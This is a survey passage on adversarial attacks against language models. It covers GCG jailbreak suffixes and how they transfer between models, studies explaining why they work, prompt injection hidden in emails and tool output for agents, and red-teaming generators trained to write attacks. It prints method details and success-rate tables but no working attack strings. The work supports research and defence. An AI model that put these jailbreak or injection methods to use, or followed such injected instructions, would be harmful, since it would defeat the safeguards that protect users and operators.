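Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a suffix that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request instead of refusing it. As with GPT-2, there is no label to flip, so the loss needs a target text. Using one particular harmful answer as the target would exclude other answers that serve the attacker just as well, and it would fit only one request. They instead used the opening of the reply:

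*L* = −ln *p*(an opening that agrees and restates the request | request, suffix)

A model whose response opens by agreeing to a request will usually go on to answer it. This target opening has the same form for every request, so an attacker can add up the losses over many requests and search for one suffix that lowers the total.

Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), shortlists and tests replacement tokens much as the 2019 search does. It differs mainly in how it chooses which position to change. The 2019 search works through the positions from left to right, and AutoPrompt picks one position before testing any replacements. GCG shortlists replacements for every position, tests a random sample of them and keeps the best one.

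Zou and colleagues tested the effect of this small difference by using each method to fit one suffix to 25 harmful requests, then trying it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded on 98% of the new requests. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% and GCG on 84%.

### Two meanings of "universal"

In 2019, a trigger was called universal if it worked on many inputs to the same model. Since 2023, "universal" has often also meant that a suffix works on many models. A suffix can have either property without the other. It might work on 90 of 100 requests to one model and on none to another, while a suffix fitted to a single request might work on ten models but fail on every other request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language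 Models*, call the two properties intra-model and inter-model transfer.

The evidence for the first property is fairly strong. The 84% on Llama 2 probably overstates it, because the requests came from AdvBench, a repetitive collection that Zou and colleagues wrote themselves. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (later retitled), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out that 25 of AdvBench's roughly 500 requests contain the word "bomb". But they also tested GCG suffixes on requests from other collections, including requests about hate speech and controversial topics. On four models that had learned to refuse from example replies, a suffix that worked on its original 25 requests generally worked on the new ones too, though less well on one of the collections. All the requests were of similar length, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

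A suffix can work on many requests even when the search for it used only one. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of a defence, suffixes that fitted their original request well succeeded on 46% of attempts with other requests, while those that fitted it poorly succeeded on 71%, perhaps because a close fit relies on the wording of one request. Fixed suffixes can also carry over between the tasks of a model that returns verdicts, which matters when such a model is used as a grader. Liu and colleagues applied each suffix for the decision model Jev to the other datasets, each with its own question, and it flipped the verdict on 18% of the documents on average.

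### Transfer to commercial models

The dispute concerns the second property. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and one more suffix to both of those and two sizes of Guanaco, also an open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the share that each model answered.

| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
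|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
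| Any of these four suffixes succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most striking figures are in the last row, but the attacker there has up to four attempts at each request, so they don't measure the success of a universal trigger. The PaLM 2 test was also easier, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66% therefore allows up to 32 replies per request. The fourth row gives the results for one fixed suffix, which transferred to four of the five models at rates of 29% to 47% but almost never worked on Claude 2.

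Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked better on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna was partly a copy of its commercial target, and the result is weaker evidence about transfer to models with no such connection. But the suffixes also transferred to PaLM 2 and Claude 1, so this can't be the only reason they transfer.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 13 open models, using 25 requests from a more varied selection of AdvBench. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of the earlier study's string matching, which they call brittle. Six of the models (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies which ones to favour.

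They report the gain, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it. If a model gives harmful replies to 8% of requests without a suffix and 30% with one, the gain is 22 points. A negative difference counts as zero. By this measure, the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco in the 2023 study has a gain of 21 points on GPT-4 instead of 29.

Meade and colleagues fitted three suffixes to each of the three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. Since gains can't be negative, no suffix helped on these models, even though the test requests were the same ones used to find the suffixes, which should have made success easier. Suffixes from some of the groups transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training, but suffixes failed on OpenChat-3.5,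 which also had none.

Building the suffixes on preference-trained models did not solve the problem. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, or vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family. However, the suffixes from the 13B model barely worked on that model, so their failure on the 7B model is weak evidence about transfer. Two of the three produced no harmful replies, and the mean gain of 4 points implies that the third succeeded on only 3 of the 25 requests. Each search had to stop after 24 hours, and Meade and colleagues acknowledge that many had not converged by then.

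The two studies conflict less than the title of the second suggests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that transfers to preference-trained models, and that a suffix built on one set of models does not work on most others. The 2023 study doesn't contradict this, since its tests on commercial models used only a few selected suffixes. Those models may also have changed between the two studies. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publication, and Meade and colleagues mention that the companies may have made unannounced fixes.

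Preference training can't fully explain which models resist, because GPT-3.5 had it too. There is better evidence that learning to refuse from examples does not provide the same protection. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an adversarial suffix, the copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of harmful requests across five collections, about as few as the original. But GCG found working suffixes for the copy within the first few steps, while the original was much harder to attack.

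### What predicts whether a suffix carries over

Ball and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They took 100 harmful requests and, for each of four open models, used GCG to build 100 suffixes per request, or 10,000 per model. They then tested the suffixes on the other requests.

Their main measure uses a model's refusal direction, which they find by averaging the model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and a harmful request has the activation (3, 1). Its component along the refusal direction is 3. If adding a suffix changes the activation to (1, 2), the component falls to 1, so the suffix has pushed the request 2 units away from refusal. It has also moved the request 1 unit at right angles to the refusal direction.

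The push predicted success on all four models. When Ball and colleagues considered it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. Similarity between the original request and the new one multiplied the odds by at most 1.9, so a suffix built for one request is not limited to requests that resemble it. When they combined all the measures, the push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. On Vicuna, the request's position along the refusal direction before the attack mattered more, and strongly aligned requests were harder to attack. The shift at right angles had a smaller effect, raising the odds of success on two models and lowering them on the other two.

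Ball and colleagues measure the push on the same combination of request and suffix whose success they are trying to explain. A model that is about to comply should look less like one that is about to refuse, so the push is close to the outcome it predicts. The result describes what successful suffixes do inside the model more than it explains why some suffixes can do this on many requests.

Suffixes transferred more often from Llama 3.2, which resisted attack better, to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen to Llama. A public competition in deceiving AI agents had a similar outcome, although the attacks were contestants' entries and not optimized token sequences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the successful attacks on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B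 worked on Opus. Selection may partly explain this, since only a strong attack gets past a resistant model.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced GCG's effect to the few formatting tokens that follow the user's message and mark where a chat model's reply begins. They built 1,200 suffixes for the small chat model Gemma 2, each using a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

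Only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer language model, so experimenters can test a route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped the final formatting tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all successful attacks failed. Most attacks still failed under the same block when the researchers started the reply with an agreeing phrase themselves, which suggests that the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening. They also copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

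To measure how much of this output comes from the suffix, they add up the vectors that its tokens contribute and compare the sum with the total:

dominance = (suffix contribution · total) / (total · total)

If the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), the total is (4, 2), and its dot product with itself is 20. The suffix then has a dominance of (3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. In the upper half of Gemma 2's layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution almost disappeared.

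Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation in one of the later middle layers was 0.55, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suffixes identically. This leaves much of the variation unexplained. The relation remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at failed attacks, so dominance is not merely a result of success. Subhash and colleagues had found no conclusive sign of unusual attention to triggers in DistilBERT, but that model is a classifier and does not generate replies.

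Ben-Tov and colleagues used the finding to weaken the attack by scaling down the 1% of connections from the user's message to the final formatting tokens that receive the most attention. Their method requires no further training and no knowledge of which tokens belong to a suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | 1.0 point |
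| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | 0.6 points |

The models lost between 0.9 and 2.2 points on a test of general helpfulness. The attacks used suffixes built against the unprotected models, so the table does not show how well the mitigation would work against an attacker who takes it into account.

### Before or after the request

Most work on GCG places the tokens after the request, while the triggers of 2019 usually came first. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared the two positions in *Beyond Suffixes*, using five open chat models, 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4 as the judge. They built some sequences as prefixes and others as suffixes, then tested each one in both positions.

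| Model | Prefix, in front | Suffix, at the end | Prefix, either position | Suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

The prefix worked clearly better on Qwen and the suffix on Mistral. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that safety-testing only one position underestimates the risk. The last two columns support this, but in them the attacker also gets two attempts at each request, and a second attempt can only raise the success rate.

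Position mattered more when the sequences were used against another model. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when success at either the start or the end counted. Eddoubi and colleagues compared only optimized sequences, so the gain may come partly from Vicuna being generally vulnerable to strange text at the start of a message.

Success on another model depended more on the target than on the source. With either position allowed, sequences from other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on at most 5% of requests to Qwen and at most 1% of requests to Llama 2. A study of Vicuna alone would therefore make the attack look highly transferable. The Llama 2 result agrees with the weak transfer that Meade and colleagues found on that model.

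In the same experiment, successful suffixes received more attention in Llama 2's later layers, as in earlier work, but with successful prefixes the request kept most of the attention in most layers. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the reply rather than from the formatting tokens before it, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a sequence evidently doesn't have to dominate attention in the later layers to make a model comply. Suffixes often do, perhaps because they are right next to the start of the reply.

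### Results on newer models

More recent tests show large differences between the models that Zou and colleagues attacked and their successors. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports these success rates for GCG with a single attempt:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 | 26.7% |
| Llama 2 | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% |

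GPT-3.5 is still about as easy to attack as Vicuna, which counts against the idea that fixes for GCG explain the weaker results on other commercial models. The 2023 study's clearest case of transfer was to GPT-3.5, and Meade and colleagues reproduced it, but GPT-3.5 appears to be an exception among commercial models.

Agents are a different kind of target because they act on text from outside sources. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, hid an instruction in material such as an email and used GCG to choose the tokens around it. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the instruction, for example by sending a message the user had not asked for. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases. Injections built to work on many tasks did at least as well as those built for one, and they also worked on new tasks and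 new kinds of work. Those built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but a method that queried GPT-5 directly and had a language model write the text succeeded about 5% of the time.

*SALSA* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It trained a generator on suffixes from smaller models, and the generator's output succeeded on every request to three more recent open models, the largest being Olmo-3.1-32B. Two of the three belonged to families that had supplied none of the training suffixes. The paper notes that once attacks reach a 100% success rate, the rate can no longer show which is stronger. Because the generator produces new suffixes instead of reusing a fixed one, the result suggests that what makes suffixes work is partly shared between models, even when a particular suffix fails to transfer. There seem to be no published measurements for the leading commercial models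 of autumn 2026, so it is unknown whether any of this applies to them.

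## Language models that write the attacks (2022 to 2026)

The attack generators of 2017 to 2020 were small networks, each limited to one kind of text. An autoencoder trained on photo captions could write only captions, and the review generator of Ren and colleagues needed retraining for every new target model. A general language model writes fluent English on almost any subject, so the attacker only has to steer it. An instruction may be enough (prompting). The attacker can also train the model further on attacks that worked (fine-tuning), or score its attempts and train it to produce higher-scoring ones (reinforcement learning).

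### Generator, target and classifier

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used all three to look for faults in a chatbot. Developers call such testing red teaming, after the teams that play the enemy in military exercises. Their procedure is a loop:

1. The attack generator writes a question.
2. The target model replies.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive, and the question counts as a failure of the target model if the classifier flags the reply.

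The loop needs only the target model's replies. It has no correct label to preserve, because the fault is in the reply and the question itself may be polite. Perez and colleagues wanted questions that real users might ask, because failures on such questions can reveal a cause. For example, one offensive joke the chatbot told occurred 546 times in its training data. A developer can learn much less about the cause of a failure from a nonsense trigger like the one found for GPT-2 in 2019.

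The generator and the target were both Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A written introduction made the target behave as a chatbot. The classifier was a smaller Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions:

- **Zero-shot.** The generator received a one-line instruction to list questions for a conversation. It wrote 500,000, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies.
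- **Few-shot.** The instruction also contained five of those earlier questions as examples. The program drew each with probability proportional to exp(*q*/0.1), where *q* is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with *q* = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one with *q* = 0.1.
- **Supervised.** The generator trained on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, going through them only once to keep its output varied.
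- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised version, the generator received a higher reward the more offensive the classifier found the reply, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The table gives the results. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the generated questions share, so a lower score means more variety. The last row shows questions that people wrote for the earlier conversations.

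| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
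| Human writers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Adding examples to the instruction doubled the share of failures and reduced variety only slightly. With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human writers did, and its questions were nearly as varied by Self-BLEU. With the weakest penalty it drew them far more often, 42.3% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The higher rate therefore mostly reflects one weakness. That is enough for an attacker who needs a single working question, but a developer looking for many different faults would learn more from the zero-shot failures.

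Scale mattered less than one might expect, since a generator with 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies with up to 13.4% of its few-shot questions, at a Self-BLEU of 33.7. But 36% of those questions were themselves offensive, so they provoked some of the replies.

These rates all depend on the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on only 84.5% of its test examples. If it wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless replies, false positives alone could account for the entire zero-shot result. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives and recommend having other classifiers or people check the flagged cases.

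The main advantage over the older generators is that the attacker can change the attack's aim without retraining the generator. Perez and colleagues rewrote one line of the instruction to produce 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and replaced the classifier with a simple pattern search. The chatbot gave out a phone number in 3,206 replies. Some of the numbers it presented as its own belonged to real people or hospitals. They also used another automatic check to find 1,709 replies to the original questions that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of the training data.

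### Why a rewarded generator repeats itself

The penalty in the fourth method keeps the generator close to ordinary language. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the starting model writes the text *x*, *p*(*x*) the probability that the trained generator writes it, and *r*(*x*) the average reward for the target model's replies to it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective, here slightly simplified, as

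maximize E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

where E is the average over texts that the generator writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the loss of the variational autoencoder. Here it is the average of ln(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) over the generator's texts, so it grows when the generator often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. The number β sets the price of doing so.

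This objective has an exact solution:

*p*\*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve this equation for *r*(*x*) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln *Z* − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best generator is *p*\*.

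Suppose that the starting model writes a certain attack with probability 0.01, that this attack earns a reward of 1, and that everything else earns 0. At β = 0.2, the attack's weight is 0.01 × exp(5) = 1.48, and the weight of everything else is still 0.99. The attack's new probability is 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or 0.60. The same calculation for other values gives:

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the attack |
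|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.99 |

At β = 1, the trained generator is barely more useful than the starting model, while at β = 0.1 it writes almost nothing but this one attack. Because β appears in an exponent, a moderate change in the penalty can turn a generator that rarely succeeds into one that repeats a single attack. This is consistent with the steep rise in the last rows of Perez and colleagues' results.

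The example contains only one successful attack, so repeating it is the only way to succeed. If there were ten, each with a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, the optimal generator would produce each with probability 0.06 at β = 0.2. In practice, rewards differ. If two attacks start out equally probable but have rewards of 1 and 0.8, the optimal generator would produce the first 2.7 times as often as the second at β = 0.2, and 55 times as often at β = 0.05.

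Training can also stop well short of the optimum, because the program only samples texts and raises the probability of those that score well, without ever computing the formula. An attack it hasn't sampled isn't reinforced, and every success with a known attack makes the unknown ones less likely to be sampled. Hong and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't reward trying something new. They found that a larger β gave more variety but less success, while sampling more randomly raised variety only a little.

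### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues therefore added terms to the reward that favor varied questions. One term falls as a new question shares more word sequences with earlier ones, and another falls as its sentence vector becomes more similar to theirs. A third term, the entropy bonus, rewards the generator for spreading its probability over more texts. Each new question joins the set of earlier ones, so the reward is no longer a fixed *r*(*x*) and declines when the generator keeps repeating a question.

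The generator was the smallest GPT-2. When it had to make another GPT-2 continue a film review with toxic text, the added terms increased variety and left the success rate about the same. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they increased both variety and the success rate. The two measures of variety are close to the terms the generator was trained to improve, so a gain on them was to be expected.

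The study's most quoted result is that this small generator found 196 prompts to which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave toxic replies, although the model had given none in its developer's own test. The printed examples weaken the claim. The classifier gave a toxicity score of 94% to a reply that politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another flagged reply denies that college football is a real activity. These replies are confused but hardly toxic, so the generator may have found weaknesses in the classifier rather than in the target model. The paper does not report how many of the 196 prompts led to replies that a person would also judge toxic.

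According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), novelty rewards based on past output encourage variety at first, but less and less as training continues.

### Separating the goal from the style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a language model write a long, varied list of goals before training begins. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question that another model can use to judge whether a reply meets it. The attack generator then works on one goal at a time and makes several attempts, with the earlier ones included in its input.

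The generator's reward is a product of up to four factors: success, similarity to a plain example of the goal, difference from its earlier attempts at that goal, and brevity. Because the factors are multiplied, an attack that fails earns almost no reward, however original it is. If they were added, the generator could earn the reward for novelty with harmless nonsense. The reward includes brevity because the generator had learned to pad attacks with arbitrary text to make them look different.

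Measuring how much two attacks differ is difficult because they can use the same trick for different goals. Suppose the first number of a sentence vector reflects the goal and the second the style, and two attacks have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look very different. If the program removes the part that reflects the goal, both become (0, 1), their similarity is 1, and the second attack gets no reward for novelty. The entries of real sentence vectors aren't labelled, so Beutel and colleagues estimate the goal part from the vectors of the plain examples.

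The attacks on GPT-4 Turbo came from generators about the size of GPT-3.5. In the first task, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply as unsafe. Higher diversity scores mean more variety. The success rates are averages over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained generators, over three training runs.

| Method | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
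| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals, single attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals, several attempts, reward for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The first two rows show the trade-off between success rate and diversity most clearly, and the methods in the last three rows balance the two better. The comparison with novelty rewards is uncertain because that method's success rate had a spread of 42 points over the three runs. Beutel and colleagues also report that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity score, which suggests that the score may miss similarities a reader would notice.

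The goal-based method did worse on a second check, which counted an attack as successful only if the reply met the attack's assigned goal. The success rate was 15% for the generator trained on single attempts and only 3% for those trained on several. The generators had largely produced whatever text set off the moderation filter, regardless of the assigned goal. Much of the variety in their attacks was therefore in the wording rather than the kind of harm.

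The other task gives better evidence for the method. The generator had to hide an instruction in the output of a software tool so that the target model would follow it instead of answering the user. The instructions were mostly harmless, such as mentioning that the user has won a car. No general filter can recognize success on this task, so the generator could earn its reward only by meeting the assigned goal. The success rate was 2% with prompting, 32% with single attempts in training, 42% with several, and 35% with the added reward for style. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20, because the attacks had different goals.

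### Writing a trigger in one pass

These generators write whole questions or instructions. Two studies from 2024 instead trained a language model to write suffixes, which until then had required a search such as GCG. The search takes minutes or hours for each suffix. Training the model also takes effort, but it happens only once, and the model can then write each suffix as quickly as any other short text.

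Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, trained a language model to write adversarial suffixes for a given request, using successful suffixes that GCG would discard. GCG tests many thousands of candidates and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. That candidate can fail because the loss is an average over the words of the intended opening, and it can be low even when the first word is still likely to begin a refusal. When Liao and Sun tried all the candidates against Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least one succeeded for 77% of 30 harmful requests, up from 20% with the lowest-loss candidate alone. They trained their model on successful suffixes for 318 requests.

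The results on Llama-2-7B-Chat cover 100 other requests. An attack counts as a success if any of the suffixes works.

| Method | Suffixes tried | Success rate | Time for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one search for all requests | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, one search for all requests | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

With equal numbers of suffixes, the generator's success rate is five points higher, and it is about 50 times as fast. The paper also reports a success rate of only 1% when GCG searches separately for each request, but more than half of the test requests came from a group on which the same kind of search had failed. The reported times exclude preparation. GCG took 122 hours to search for suffixes for the 100 test requests one by one, so the searches that produced the training data, which began with 445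 requests, probably took several hundred hours.

The near-perfect success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Of the 200 suffixes AmpleGCG generated for each request, an average of 11 worked, or about one in 18. A single suffix is therefore unreliable, and the attack would be much weaker against an operator who blocks users after a few refused requests. The suffixes are as unreadable as GCG's because the generator learned from GCG's suffixes.

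In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write suffixes that read like English. Training alternates between searching for suffixes and training the generator on those found, which gives the next search a better start. The search uses the generator's predictions to look for suffixes that make the target model more likely to comply and are still probable under an ordinary language model. This training method avoids passing a gradient through the choice of words, a problem earlier groups had handled with Gumbel-softmax. The method needs the target model's probabilities during training, but not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and report that it did not yield an effective generator.

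Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one to two seconds, while the searches take 20 minutes to several hours. By the paper's estimate, it is about 800 times faster. Only the generator is universal, because it writes a different suffix for each request, and that suffix can refer to the request's subject.

### Language models against ordinary classifiers

Prompted language models can also rewrite a given text so that a model mislabels it, as TextFooler and BERT-Attack do. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced PromptAttack, in which a language model attacks itself. The prompt contains a text, its correct label, and a request for a version that keeps the meaning but that the model would label differently. It also includes one of nine instructions, three each for changing letters, words and whole sentences. The same model then classifies its rewrite. PromptAttack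 makes one request per instruction and does not search over words.

An automatic filter discards rewrites that differ too much from the original. Rewrites that change letters or words may alter at most 15% of the words. All rewrites must also reach a minimum BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts using BERT's word vectors. The table shows the success rates against GPT-3.5 for some of the instructions, first with the instruction alone and then with five examples of the requested change. The averages cover six tests, including inference and the detection of duplicate questions.

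| Requested change | Film reviews | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change up to two letters | 17.8% / 18.9% | 14.6% / 16.6% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% / 6.4% | 3.2% / 6.8% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% / 33.7% | 9.7% / 13.4% |
| Add a meaningless user name at the end | 22.4% / 25.8% | 13.7% / 15.2% |
| Paraphrase | 10.4% / 39.2% | 9.6% / 15.0% |
| Change the sentence structure | 17.6% / 48.9% | 11.8% / 17.0% |
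| Any of the nine instructions succeeds | 56.0% / 75.2% | 42.5% / 48.3% |

The headline figures come from the last row, where the attacker has nine attempts at each text. A single instruction with examples succeeded 12.5% of the time on average. Synonym replacement did worst. The best attacks of 2019 and 2020 relied on it, but they could change more words and check each change against the target model. For comparison, texts from AdvGLUE, a collection of attacks built mostly against BERT-like models, misled GPT-3.5 in 25.5% of cases. PromptAttack may do better than AdvGLUE partly because it writes its attacks for the model it tests.

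The main weakness is that the rewritten sentences may no longer deserve their original labels. The prompt calls for a sentence that keeps the original meaning but that the model will label differently, and the easiest way to get a different label is to change the meaning. BERTScore is a poor check against this because changing one word can reverse a review while leaving most of the vectors as they were. Paraphrases and restructured sentences are also exempt from the 15% limit, and their success rate on film reviews jumped when the model saw examples. The examples may have taught it to write better paraphrases, or ones that change the sentiment more.

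The transfer results leave the same doubt. The texts that GPT-3.5 wrote against itself succeeded 48.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, but 65% and 74% on two sizes of Llama 2. The Llama models may simply be weaker classifiers. But, as with CAT-Gen, rewrites that no longer deserve their original label would also seem to transfer. (Transfer in the other direction is uncertain for a simpler reason. The figures for texts from the smaller Llama tested on the larger one are identical, in all six tests, to those for the direct attack on the larger one, so one set is probably a copying error.)

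Later studies have given the rewriting model more help. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), several language models work together to attack a classifier that is itself a language model, given an instruction but no special training. Under the paper's definition, an adversarial text must keep the original meaning.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares three language models with human attackers on the same task. Each attacker paraphrases a statement to change the verdict of a classifier that separates truths from lies, and sees the classifier's confidence after every attempt. The researchers did not select or edit the models' paraphrases before human raters judged them, which avoids one way of inflating the results. Raters have to compare each paraphrase's meaning with that of the original. They can't just label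 the paraphrase, as they could with a film review, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what happened, and a reader usually can't tell that from the text.

*JevOut*, which adds background sentences instead of rewriting the text, has the clearest evidence from human checks among recent attacks on models that return verdicts. It redirected about 56% of the correct answers with text that people would accept, assuming its unchecked successes would pass the human check as often as the checked ones did. PromptAttack's figure is 48.3%, but its text has passed only an automatic check.

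## Edited, prefixed and generated attacks compared (2020 to 2026)

Any type of attack can change a model's predicted label by changing the text's meaning, so a fair comparison needs human judgments of the texts as well as success rates. Three re-tests of published attacks collected human judgments, but they cover word edits far better than prefixes or generated text.

### What readers make of edited texts

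Morris and colleagues re-tested TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten answers per example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the original and altered text side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). In another task, workers saw single sentences from film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They suspected 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals.

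Morris and colleagues used further ratings to find how similar two words or two sentences must be for people to agree that they mean the same thing. From these, they set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, and they added a grammar checker. They then ran TextFooler's search against BERT with these constraints.

| Dataset | Meaning score, old rules | Meaning score, new rules | Attack success, old rules | Attack success, new rules |
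|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

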